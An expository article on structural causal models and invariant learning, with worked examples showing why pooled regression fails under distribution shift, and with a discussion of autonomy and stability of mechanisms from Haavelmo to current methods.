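# Structural causal models in invariant learning: stable and unstable causal relations

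## Structural causal models, environments and interventions

Invariant learning is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for building predictors that keep working when conditions change. The methods use data from several settings, such as different hospitals, countries, years or laboratory conditions. They search for relations between variables that hold in every setting and base their predictions on those. To explain why some relations hold and others fail, researchers describe the source of the data with a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and chance.

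Ordinary supervised learning does not use a structural causal model. It assumes that training data and future data come independently from the same probability distribution, and it works very well where that is roughly true. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how it can fail elsewhere with a thought experiment about photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other stand on grass. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs between them, which is a reason to distrust it.

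### The model and its graph

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define a structural causal model (SCM) over variables X1, ..., Xn as a set of n assignments together with a joint distribution for n noise variables U1, ..., Un. Each assignment has the form

Xi := fi(PAi, Ui)

Here PAi is the set of direct causes of Xi, fi is a deterministic function, and Ui is a noise term that stands for all other influences on Xi, including unmeasured ones. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms. The sign ":=" means that the right side determines the value of the variable on the left. One can often solve the equation for one of the causes, but the result does not describe how that cause comes about.

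The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its children are its direct effects, and its descendants are all the variables it affects, directly or through other variables. Most work assumes that the graph has no cycles. One can then generate data by sampling the noise variables and computing the others in order, causes before effects.

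A second common assumption is that the noise variables are independent of each other, which rules out hidden common causes. If an unmeasured quantity influences two of the variables, it enters both of their noise terms and makes them dependent. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a toy example with two genes that show the same strong correlation with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, whereas gene B merely shares a common cause with it. Both genes are equally useful for predicting the trait from measured gene activity, but knocking out gene A lowers the trait, while knocking out gene B has no effect on it.

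With no cycles and no hidden common causes, the joint distribution splits into one term per variable:

P(X1, ..., Xn) = P(X1 | PA1) × P(X2 | PA2) × ... × P(Xn | PAn)

Each term in the causal factorization is a mechanism, meaning the distribution of a variable given its direct causes, or equivalently one equation of the model together with the distribution of its noise. Probability theory allows many other ways of splitting the same joint distribution, and a single dataset can't show which one is causal. The causal split has an advantage when the joint distribution changes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, with altitude A and average annual temperature T. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of A and T differ. In the causal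 split, P(A) × P(T | A), only the first term differs, because the physics that makes high places cold is nearly the same in both countries. In the reverse split, P(T) × P(A | T), both terms generally differ.

### Interventions and environments

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. In the equations, it replaces the corresponding assignments. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, as in a gene knock-out, and so removes the arrows into it. A soft intervention changes the variable's function or noise and may leave it dependent on its parents. Interventions need not be deliberate. Schölkopf and colleagues count drifting tastes, or a mismatch between a carefully controlled training set and the conditions of use, as changes of the same kind.

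An environment is a setting in which data are collected. Different environments are modelled with the same causal graph but with some mechanisms changed. If a hard intervention cuts an arrow, the arrow can stay in the common graph, and the new equation just doesn't use it. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the examples of data from ten countries, with each record's country known, and an economic time series split into blocks of consecutive dates. He distinguishes the observed environments from a much larger collection that also includes unobserved ones, such as other countries or future economic conditions. The aim is to predict well across the larger collection, including in the worst case, using data only from the observed environments.

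We usually don't know which mechanisms differ between two environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider environments that arise from unknown and imprecisely controlled interventions. Their method requires only that the data be grouped into environments and that the equation for the target variable Y, including the distribution of its noise, be the same in all of them. The inputs may follow any distribution. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, adopt the linear form of this restriction, in which Y is the same weighted sum of its parents plus noise in every environment. The noise is independent of the parents and has a fixed distribution, but they note that it may well be correlated with inputs that are not parents, especially descendants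 of Y.

Arjovsky and colleagues set a weaker condition. They consider an environment valid if the graph stays free of cycles, the mean of Y given its parents stays the same, and the variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range. The noise in Y may therefore grow or shrink. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) likewise lets the distribution of the target given its causes change as long as its mean stays the same. The weaker condition is enough for predicting a mean under squared error, because a change in the noise level alters the size of the errors but not the best prediction. It is too weak for methods that check whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment.

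### Reading independence from a graph

Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them adds no information about the other. A causal graph implies a list of such independences, and d-separation (the "d" is for "directional") is the rule for finding them from the graph. The rule uses only three patterns to determine whether information can pass along a path, which is any sequence of connected arrows, regardless of their direction.

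In a chain A → B → C, A helps predict C unless B is already known. For example, if altitude affects snow cover only through temperature, then altitude helps predict snow cover, but it adds no information once the temperature is known.

In a fork, A ← B → C, A and C share the cause B. Stork numbers and human birth rates are correlated in European data, and Schölkopf and colleagues suggest economic development as a possible common cause. If that were the whole explanation, the correlation would vanish among countries at the same level of development.

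In a collider, A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are independent, but learning B makes them dependent. *Conditional Independence and d-Separation*, a teaching text, gives the example of a wet-floor sign that somebody puts out because of either rain or spilled tea. Rain and spilled tea are unrelated, but someone who sees the sign and hears that nobody spilled any tea will conclude that it rained. Learning a further consequence of the common effect, such as a colleague's complaint about the sign, would also make the two causes dependent, but less strongly.

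Given a set of known variables, a path is open if every collider on it is in the set or has a descendant in the set, and no other variable on the path is in the set. Two variables are d-separated given that set if no path between them is open. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a UCLA causality blog, represents hidden common causes as two-headed arrows between the affected variables and traces paths through them in the usual way.

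*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) reviews the theorem that the d-separation rule finds exactly the independences that hold in all distributions with the factorisation above. An open path does not guarantee dependence in a particular distribution, since two influences can cancel. The paper also describes a method that is useful when environments change, which adds an extra parent to a variable to represent the parameters of its mechanism. If the graph separates this parent from the target, given the inputs, then the prediction does not depend on those parameters.

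D-separation cannot determine the direction of every arrow. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same conditional independence, so a single dataset may fit both equally well. Zhang and colleagues start from this limitation, noting that data from one distribution generally cannot distinguish the causes of a target from other variables associated with it, and that differences between environments provide additional evidence.

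### A three-variable example

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small model that shows most of the difficulty, and it will serve as the running example from here on:

X1 := N(0, s),  Y := X1 + N(0, s),  X2 := Y + N(0, 1)

N(0, s) stands for a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s. The graph is the chain X1 → Y → X2, so the inputs include one cause and one effect of the target Y. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. Because s appears in the equations for X1 and Y, both of their mechanisms differ between environments, while the mechanism of X2 stays the same. Y's equation keeps its form, and its mean given X1 is always X1, but its noise is larger in the second environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow this change in noise, but Peters and colleagues do not.

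Take the linear rule a·X1 + b·X2 and choose the weights that minimise the average squared error. The variances and covariances follow from the equations. X1 has variance s, and its covariance with Y and with X2 is s in both cases. X2 has variance 2s + 1 and covariance 2s with Y. The best weights make the error uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two conditions:

a·s + b·s = s

a·s + b·(2s + 1) = 2s

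From the first, a = 1 − b. Putting this into the second gives b·(s + 1) = s, and hence

a = 1/(s + 1),  b = s/(s + 1)

X1 and X2 are estimates of Y with independent errors, whose variances are s and 1 respectively. The best way to combine two such estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. When Y is noisier, X1 is a less accurate estimate, so X2 gets more weight. The weight on X2 is 10/11 (about 0.91) in the first environment and 20/21 (about 0.95) in the second.

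Using X2 alone does not remove the variation, because its weight is then s/(s + ½). Predicting a cause from its effect in this way is known as anticausal prediction, and the best rule for it depends on how much the cause itself varies. Only the regression on X1 alone has the same weight everywhere, namely 1. (Strictly, the rule that ignores both inputs and always predicts 0 is constant too, but it is of little use.)

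### What pooled learning does

The standard method of machine learning is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). One picks a measure of error and then chooses the predictor with the smallest average error over the training examples. With several environments, pooled learning means merging all the data and doing just that. In the running example, with equally many examples from each environment, every variance and covariance in the merged data is the average of its two values. As all of them are linear in s, the result is the same as for a single environment with s = 15. The pooled rule is therefore

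prediction = (1/16)·X1 + (15/16)·X2

with an average squared error of 15/16, or about 0.94. The rule "predict X1" has an average error of 15 on the same data. Anyone who compares the two on held-out data from the training environments will choose the pooled rule without hesitation, and as long as nothing else changes they will be right.

Now suppose an intervention cuts the link between X2 and Y by replacing the equation for X2 with X2 := N(0, 1), with s at 15. The error of the pooled rule becomes (15/16)·X1 plus the noise in Y minus (15/16)·X2. These terms are independent, so their variances add, and the mean squared error is 13.2 + 15 + 0.9 = 29.1. The mean squared error of "predict X1" is still 15. Always predicting 0 would give 30, so the pooled rule has lost nearly all its value. A few more cases, worked out from the same equations, show which changes increase the pooled rule's error.

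| Environment | Pooled rule | Predict X1 | Predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10 (training) | 0.92 | 10 | 20 |
| s = 20 (training) | 0.96 | 20 | 40 |
| s = 100, X2 as before | 1.27 | 100 | 200 |
| s = 0.1, X2 as before | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| s = 15, X2 := N(0, 1) | 29.1 | 15 | 30 |
| s = 15, X2 := 1,000,000 | about 880 billion | 15 | 30 |

Changes in s alone do the pooled rule little harm in absolute terms, even far outside the training range. At very small s it is worse than "predict X1", because X1 has become the better predictor and the pooled weights do not reflect this, but its error never exceeds 1 there. Very large errors come from changes to X2's equation, and the training data contain no example of such a change. If an intervention can set X2 to any value, every rule that gives X2 some weight has infinite worst-case error. So does every rule that gives X1 a weight other than 1,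 since an intervention can also set X1 to any value. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that "predict X1" is the only rule with a finite worst-case error over all valid environments.

Neither more data nor a different mixture of the two environments would help. The weights above are already those for an unlimited sample, and any mixture puts between 10/11 and 20/21 of the weight on X2. Minimising the larger of the two training errors leads to the upper end of that range. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some regularity conditions, minimising the worst training error amounts to pooling with unequal weights.

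Pooling the data hides which regression is stable across the two environments. Separate regressions would have shown that the weights change between environments when X1 and X2 are both predictors, but that the weight on X1 stays the same when it is the only predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise criticize the common practice of shuffling data before splitting them into training and test sets, because it erases information about how the distribution varies between sources. Their method keeps the environments separate and looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same predictor is optimal in all of them.

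It is less clear how much to infer from the change in weights. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) divides predictors into those tied to a stable causal mechanism behind the target and those that are predictive only through associations specific to an environment. X2 does not fit neatly into the second group, because it is a real effect of Y, produced by a mechanism that was identical in both training environments. The weights changed because Y became noisier. Their change is evidence that the two-input rule depends on something that varies, which is a weaker claim than that the link from Y to X2 is about to break. Whether to accept an error of 15 instead of 0.94 depends on whether that link will persist, and the regressions alone cannot determine this. It remains to be explained which relations can be expected to persist and how a learner can find them with data from only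 a few environments.

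## What makes a causal mechanism stable or unstable

A mechanism is stable if it is the same in all the environments considered, and unstable if it differs between some of them. Economists argued about this idea long before machine learning researchers took it up, and most of the difficulties the economists met also arise in invariant learning.

### Autonomy, modularity and invariance

In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his monograph on probability in econometrics, Trygve Haavelmo (1944) imagines testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests might give a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, good enough for driving at a prescribed speed. But the relation doesn't explain how the car works, and it may break down as soon as any working part changes, because it holds only while many other relations also hold. Haavelmo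 says that such a relation has very little autonomy, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous with respect to the car, since they describe some parts of it whatever happens in the others.

Haavelmo then defined autonomy more exactly. He considered the class of all structures (systems of equations) that might describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation, and some measure of the size of its subclasses. A relation is autonomous with respect to the subclass of structures in which it holds, and its degree of autonomy increases with the size of that subclass relative to the whole class. He called a relation confluent if it results from combining several others. A confluent relation usually has less autonomy than each of the relations it combines, and never has more.

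One of his examples shows how a confluent relation can mislead. Suppose that prices rise in proportion to the amount by which bank lending exceeds saving, and that a higher interest rate reduces this excess. Suppose also that for some years the banks raise their rate whenever lending exceeds saving, to protect their liquidity. In data from those years, prices and the interest rate rise and fall together. A government that relied on this relation would make the banks lower their rates to reduce inflation, but the lower rates would increase it. The relation depended on the rule the banks followed, which the new policy ended.

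Modularity is the assumption that one equation in a system can change while all the others stay intact. Even then, the solved form of the system, which gives each variable in terms of quantities determined outside the system, will generally change throughout. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the modern treatment of interventions to a passage that Haavelmo wrote in 1943, in which a government adjusts its spending to hold national income at a fixed level. Haavelmo altered the equation for income and kept the equations for consumption and investment. Later authors instead deleted the manipulated variable's equation, which amounts to a hard intervention.

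Philosophers of science reached a similar notion by asking what makes something an explanation. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that an explanatory relation must in principle support interventions and must be invariant, meaning that it stays the same when various other things change. He distinguishes being invariant from being a law of nature. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to its load only up to a certain load, so the relation is not a universal law, but within that range it correctly predicts how far another weight will stretch the spring.

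### Three claims that come apart

The principle of independent causal mechanisms brought these ideas into machine learning. In *Assumptions for Causal Inference*, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) discuss altitude A and temperature T in Austria and Switzerland. If altitude causes temperature, P(A) can in principle change without changing P(T | A), and the two are autonomous objects in the world. If something changes the temperature instead, it is hard to think of P(A | T) as a mechanism still in place, and they doubt that such a mechanism exists at all.

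Discussions of the principle often conflate three claims. Modularity means that for each mechanism, some possible intervention would change it without changing the others. Independence means that knowing one mechanism, or how it has changed, gives no information about another. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that a change in conditions usually alters only a few mechanisms.

The running example satisfies only modularity. An intervention could change the variance of X1 without changing the other mechanisms. But the mechanisms are not independent, because in both training environments the same number s is the variance of X1 and the variance of the noise in Y, so the noise level in one can be worked out from the other. The change between environments is not sparse either, since it affects two of the three mechanisms. Independence can also hold without sparsity, if every mechanism changes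 but the changes are independent of each other.

Modularity can also fail if the equations are the wrong ones. Cartwright (1989), in *A Case Study in Realism*, recounts an example of Frisch's in which two fundamental equations combine into a simpler one whose three coefficients all depend on the same underlying parameters. A policy that changes one coefficient may therefore change the others, and the simpler equation does not show how.

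Sparsity gives a learner reason to hope that a particular mechanism, such as the target's, will be the same in a new environment. Independence matters because a rule can look invariant by coincidence. Suppose that in the running example the noise in X2 had variance s/5 instead of 1, which makes it 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second. All three mechanisms now differ between the environments, yet the best rule puts a weight of 1/6 on X1 and 5/6 on X2 in both. The weights look invariant only because all the variances grew in proportion, and they would be wrong if only one of them grew. If mechanisms change independently, such a coincidence is unlikely, and it becomes less likely with every further environment.

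Sparsity is the most doubtful of these claims as a general rule, because it must depend on the domain. A move from one hospital to another, for example, may change the patients, equipment, admission rules and diagnosis coding all at once. Modularity has a more philosophical problem. Deciding whether an action intervened on X alone requires knowing whether it affected other variables only through X, which is already a causal question. One solution is to take a set of elementary actions as given and define the causal structure as the one in which each action changes a single mechanism. Modularity is then true by definition, but whether any causal graph fits the actions remains open.

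### Four kinds of change

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) distinguishes several ways the mechanism of a variable V can change.

An arbitrary change replaces P(V | parents) with any other distribution of V given the same parents. An example is the style of chest X-rays (text, orientation, colouring), which depends on the hospital department's protocols and equipment and may be quite different in another department.

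A mean shift changes only the intercept of a linear equation. In environment e, the equation is V := c_e + λ1·X1 + ... + λk·Xk + U, where only c_e depends on the environment.

A change in the strength of the edge X → V is a change in the natural direct effect of X on V. This effect is the average change in V when X goes from x to x′ while V's other parents keep the values they would have had with X at x. In a linear equation, the effect equals λ·(x′ − x), where λ is the coefficient on X, so a change in the edge's strength is a change in λ.

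A change in the noise alters the distribution of U but leaves the function unchanged. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) studies environments that differ only in this way. Montagna calls their mechanisms invariant because he takes a mechanism to be the function alone. Under the definition above, which includes the noise in the mechanism, these mechanisms are unstable.

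The following table shows each kind of change to the equation for X2 in the running example, with s = 15. The rule "predict X1" has a mean squared error of 15 in every row.

| Change to the mechanism of X2 | New equation | Error of the pooled rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | X2 := Y + N(0, 1) | 0.94 |
| Edge at half strength | X2 := 0.5·Y + N(0, 1) | 8.4 |
| Mean shift of 4 | X2 := Y + 4 + N(0, 1) | 15 |
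| Noise variance of 17 | X2 := Y + N(0, 17) | 15 |
| Arbitrary | X2 := 1,000,000 | about 880 billion |

The pooled rule does worse than "predict X1" only if the mean shifts by more than 4 (four standard deviations of the original noise), the noise variance rises above 17, or the edge loses about 70% of its strength. The risk of relying on an unstable mechanism therefore depends on how far the mechanism can move, which the label "unstable" does not indicate.

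The kinds of change also overlap. One can write a mean shift as a change in the mean of the noise. If the noise may take any form, a change in the noise can produce all the other kinds too. Let U be a randomly drawn rule that assigns a value of V to every possible combination of the parents' values. The equation "apply the rule U to the parents" stays fixed, but every possible P(V | parents) results from some distribution of U. Saying that only the noise changes therefore doesn't limit how P(V | parents) can change unless one also restricts the function or the noise.

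Montagna makes strong assumptions. The noise variables are independent and Gaussian, each environment rescales them, and a smooth, invertible function maps all the noise variables to all the observed ones. Under these and a few technical conditions, he proves that two additional environments are enough to identify the whole causal graph. Shifting the mean of the noise would not work, because it moves the distribution without changing its shape.

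### Invariance of the distribution or only of the mean

Bühlmann requires that the whole distribution of Y, given some set of inputs, be the same in every environment. If Y's equation and noise distribution stay the same, Y's parents are such a set, no matter how the distribution of the inputs changes. He calls the proof trivial and traces the insight to Haavelmo.

In the running example, only the mean of Y given X1 is invariant, because the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. An invariant mean is enough for prediction under squared error, but not for estimating a range or the probability of exceeding a threshold. The interval that contains Y 95% of the time is X1 ± 6.2 in the first environment and X1 ± 8.8 in the second, and the probability that Y exceeds X1 by more than 5 is about 6% in the first and 13% in the second. If Y is binary, such as dead or alive,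 an invariant mean makes the whole distribution invariant, because the mean determines the probability of each value.

Haavelmo and the econometrician Herman Wold disagreed on a related point at a meeting of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in the 1960s. Haavelmo had suggested that what stays invariant may be a coefficient β, such as a demand elasticity, rather than the expected value of y given x. Wold, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, replied that he could not see what the right side of y = βx represented if not that expected value. He added that it is easy to find cases where the expected value is invariant regardless of the form of the probability laws, a kind of invariance that concerns only the mean.

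Wold was right about the cases, but his question has an answer. Pearl discusses a system from Haavelmo's 1943 paper in which two variables determine each other, y := a·x + noise and x := b·y + noise. Here the expected value of y given x is not a·x. The coefficient a is the change in the average of y when someone raises x by one unit from outside the system. With a = b = 0.5 and independent noise terms of equal variance, the slope of the regression of y on x is 0.8. If the variance of the noise in y quadruples, the slope rises to 1.25, while a is still 0.5. A causal coefficient can thus stay the same while the conditional distribution and the conditional mean change. Hidden common causes can produce the same result in models without such loops.

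### Causal relations that are not stable

Cartwright uses Haavelmo's example of a car to separate causality from stability. Pressing the accelerator causes the car to speed up, but this relation is unstable because it depends on how the parts of the engine happen to fit together. She also cites super-exogeneity, an econometric notion that Engle, Hendry and Richard introduced in 1983 for variables that policymakers can rely on. Such a variable must be a cause, meet certain conditions for estimation, and keep its effects when other things change. The last requirement would be unnecessary if causes were always stable.

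All four combinations of the two properties occur.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Higher altitude lowers the temperature, in Austria as in Switzerland | Asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia, under one hospital's admission policy |
| **Not causal** | A flash of lightning predicts thunder, because one electrical discharge causes both | A red arrow points to the best move, in one second-hand book of chess puzzles |

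The chess book example comes from *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020), which describes two used puzzle books, one with red arrows on the diagrams and the other with handwritten solutions. A reader can solve any puzzle in the same book by following the marks, but only someone who has learned to play chess can solve the puzzles in a new one. The arrow is there because the move is good, and drawing an arrow for a bad move would not make it better. In the lightning example, the flash does not cause the thunder either, but the mechanisms that link them are the same everywhere.

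Caruana and colleagues reported the asthma case in 2015, and Subbaswamy and colleagues use it to introduce unstable relations. A model was trained on the records of hospitalised patients to predict who would die of pneumonia, and was intended for triage, to help decide whom to admit. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma did reduce the risk of death in that hospital, because the admission policy made asthmatic patients more likely to go directly to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But triage happens before admission, so a model that rates asthmatics as low-risk would send home the kind of patients the policy had protected.

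The unstable mechanism is P(intensive care | asthma). Subbaswamy and colleagues regard P(death | pneumonia, asthma, intensive care) as stable, so if the data had included intensive care, predictions from all three variables would not have depended on the admission policy. (Even then there is a snag. At triage nobody has decided about intensive care, so one would have to ask for the patient's risk with it and without it.)

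### An unrecorded moderator

Missing variables also cause trouble for the definition of stability itself. Consider the equation

Y := M·X + U

where M is either 0 or 1 and is independent of X and U. M is a moderator, which means that it determines how strongly X affects Y. One might think of a drug with dose X that works only in people who carry a certain gene. Suppose that 80% of people carry it in one environment and 30% in another, and that nobody has recorded who does. The slope of Y on X is the average of M, so it is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second. Yet the equation for Y never changed.

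The mechanism of Y can be stable in one correct model of this situation and unstable in another, depending on which variables each model contains. If the model includes M, then Y's parents are M and X, P(Y | M, X) is the same in every environment, and the mechanism that produces M is the unstable one. If the model omits M, the noise term in Y's equation includes both M and U. The distribution of this larger noise term differs between environments, and so does P(Y | X), which makes the mechanism of Y unstable.

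In the smaller model, the edge X → Y has become weaker by Subbaswamy and colleagues' definition, since an extra unit of X adds 0.8 to Y on average in the first environment and only 0.3 in the second. One can equally well describe this as a change in the noise, with the function fixed. Neither the distribution of Y given X nor its mean is invariant. In the second environment, the squared error of the rule "0.8·X" is 0.25·X² larger than that of the best rule that does not use M.

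Haavelmo distinguished an omitted factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a given dataset comes from it. A relation that leaves out many factors can persist if they have little potential influence, or if they have a lot but rarely change. The gene is an example of the second case if the factor is taken to be the share of carriers in a population. While that share stays at 80%, the slope stays at 0.8, so it doesn't reveal that a factor is missing.

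### Stable relative to what?

Given this example, one could object that if stability depends on which variables researchers record and which environments they compare, it seems to be a property of the description rather than of the world.

Haavelmo called autonomy a highly relative concept, since any system of relations might follow from a still more basic one. But once the variables and environments are fixed, whether P(Y | X) is the same in every environment is a matter of fact. Wold concluded that people who build models without experiments should specify a model's intended domain of validity by stating which regularities they rely on.

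Some descriptions are also more autonomous than others. Wold notes that his colleagues used "autonomy" in two senses. In Frisch's sense, a feature such as a parameter is autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. The economist Tjalling Koopmans used the word for a relation that one can take out of one model and insert into another. The equation that includes M is autonomous in Koopmans's sense because it works in any population once one knows the share of carriers there, but the regression of Y on X is not.

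Economists call a version of this objection the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas attributed the failed predictions of the macroeconomic models of the 1960s and 1970s to equations that changed whenever policy did. Pearl replies that a model can include such side effects. If a policy meant to raise X also changes something else, it is a mistake to ask what would happen if only X were higher. The person asking is responsible for asking about everything the policy changes.

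This is a good reply for someone who advises on a known policy and knows roughly what else it will disturb. It is too easy as a general defence of stability, because one can make any mechanism stable by adding the name of the environment to its parents. "The slope is 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.3 in environment 2" is true in both environments, but it doesn't help predict the slope in a third. An added variable helps only if someone thinks of adding it and its values recur, so that what one learns about carriers of the gene in one place applies to carriers elsewhere.

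The objection is therefore strongest where invariant learning is most needed, when the changes are unknown and the data come from only a few environments. Haavelmo distinguished autonomy, which concerns hypothetical changes, from observed persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur. Data can show only persistence, so if the share of carriers is 80% in both training environments, P(Y | X) is the same in both, and comparing them can't reveal that it would change in a third environment where the share is 30%. More environments help to the extent that they include the kinds of changes that will occur later.

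Haavelmo did not believe that any formal method could settle which relations are autonomous. He called finding them an art that depended on "intuition and factual knowledge". He took some comfort in the fact that economists who tried to list the important factors usually ran out of ideas quickly, and that many of the factors they listed had practically no influence in the data. But he also saw a danger that researchers would drop a factor from the theory because it had barely moved so far and looked superfluous, and then be unable to explain the next break.

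## When a prediction stays valid although some mechanisms change

Whether a predictor stays valid depends on where the changes are in the causal graph. Most of the mechanisms around it can change without affecting its validity, but some changes make it fail even if the mechanism linking its input to the target stays the same. Researchers therefore add the changes to the graph and use d-separation to find which inputs keep the prediction valid.

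### Drawing the changes

In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) merge the models of all environments into one by adding a variable E, whose value is the environment's label. E has no causes and has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. The equation of each such variable takes E as an extra input and applies that environment's version of the mechanism. In the merged model, the environment of each observation is drawn at random, with every label equally likely. Conditioning on E = e recovers the distribution in environment e.

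A selection diagram, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim proposed in 2011, has a separate node for each unstable mechanism instead of a single E. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use such diagrams when a modeller knows in advance what may change. In their example, a hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, and both effects should be the same everywhere. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer and also of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. How readily they do so varies between hospitals, and the selection variable S therefore points at aspirin use:

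S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer,  aspirin → pain ← cancer

In their work on kinds of change, Subbaswamy and colleagues mark unstable edges instead. If a variable's whole mechanism can change, they mark every edge into that variable, and if only the effect of one parent can change, they mark only the edge from that parent. A variable with no parents has no incoming edge to mark, so they suggest adding a node that represents its mechanism. The marks are more specific than an arrow from E, which allows the mechanism to change in any way.

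### The separation criterion

Let Z be the set of inputs that a predictor uses. The criterion is then:

P(Y | Z) is the same in every environment if Z d-separates Y from E.

The result holds because the enlarged model is an ordinary structural causal model, so d-separation implies independence. If Z separates Y from E, then P(Y | Z, E = e) = P(Y | Z) for every e, so the distribution of Y given Z is the same in every environment. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, call a set of inputs with this property intervention stable.

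To apply the criterion, one traces every path from E to Y and checks whether Z closes it. In the cancer example, with S in the place of E, there are two paths. One runs through smoking and has a collider at aspirin, and the other runs through pain and has a collider there. Both are closed as long as the predictor uses neither variable. Using aspirin opens the path through smoking. Using pain opens it too, because pain is a descendant of aspirin. With smoking unrecorded, the only invariant set is therefore the empty one, and the diagnostic tool shrinks to the overall cancer rate. (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria get around this with a hypothetical intervention that removes the unstable mechanism.)

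If the records included smoking, the set of smoking, aspirin and pain would be invariant, because smoking would close the first path and aspirin the second. Aspirin use would then be a safe input even though its own mechanism is unstable. Leaving out aspirin while keeping pain would do harm, because the path S → aspirin → pain ← cancer would be open.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. P(Y | Z) can be invariant without separation if several changes offset each other exactly. Many theorems exclude such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the distribution corresponds to a separation in the graph. The graph also cannot show that a change affects only the noise level. In the original running example, E has an arrow to Y that no input can block, although the mean of Y given X1 is invariant.

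### The target's parents

If the mechanism of Y is stable, so that E has no arrow to Y, then Y's parents form an invariant set of inputs. Bühlmann proves this directly from the equation for Y. A second proof uses the graph, and it also helps in judging whether other sets are invariant.

Every path from E reaches Y through a parent or a child of Y. If it comes through a parent, the arrow points from that parent into Y, so the parent is not a collider on the path. Because the parent is an input, it blocks the path. If the path comes through a child, its first arrow points away from E and its last arrow points away from Y, so two arrows must meet head to head somewhere between them. The collider nearest to Y is a descendant of Y, and it blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants is an input. None of these can be an input, because all inputs are parents of Y, and a parent that was also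 a descendant of Y would create a cycle.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) applies this result to people who change their own data once they know how a predictor works. An insurer might find that a car's colour and its number of safety features both predict claims. Drivers who want a lower premium can choose another colour, which changes the prediction but not the risk, or install safety features, which changes both. If the predictor uses only causes of Y, nobody can get a more favourable prediction by changing an effect of Y or a variable that is merely correlated with Y.

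The prediction error can change even when P(Y | Z) is invariant. Kühne and colleagues point out that the error of the parent-based rule is the same everywhere if Y is a function of its parents plus independent noise. Otherwise, it can grow when the inputs shift to a region where Y is harder to predict. They also note that interventions can produce input values that never occurred in training, where a learner has to extrapolate even if the relation is invariant.

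### Hidden common causes

The graph-based proof assumed that the inputs include all of Y's parents. Bühlmann requires only that the noise in Y be independent of Y's recorded parents and have the same distribution in every environment. Variables can go unrecorded as long as this condition holds.

| Unrecorded variable | Do Y's recorded parents form an invariant set? |
|---|---|
| Affects only Y, with the same distribution everywhere | Yes, it is part of the noise in Y |
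| Affects only Y, with a distribution that varies (the gene in the drug example) | Not in general |
| Affects several inputs, but affects Y only through its recorded parents | Yes |
| Affects Y directly and also one of Y's recorded parents | Not in general |

A small model shows what goes wrong in the last row. Let H be unrecorded:

W := N(0, w),  H := N(0, 1),  X1 := W + H + N(0, s),  Y := X1 + H + N(0, 1)

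Suppose that w differs between environments and s is always 1. The equation for Y never changes, and X1 is its only recorded parent, but the slope of Y on X1 is 1 + 1/(w + 2), which is 1.33 for w = 1 and 1.17 for w = 4. The slope changes because X1 helps predict Y partly through the information it contains about H, and it contains less of that information when W varies more. In the graph, using X1 opens the path E → W → X1 ← H → Y. Adding W as an input closes the path, and the best rule is then 1.5·X1 − 0.5·W in every environment. A stable prediction therefore needs W as an input, although W is not a parent of Y.

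If s changes instead, no choice of inputs makes the distribution of Y invariant. When X1 is an input, its weight falls from 1.5 to 1.2 as s rises from 1 to 4, and including W doesn't prevent this because E now points directly at X1. When X1 is left out, the path E → X1 → Y is open.

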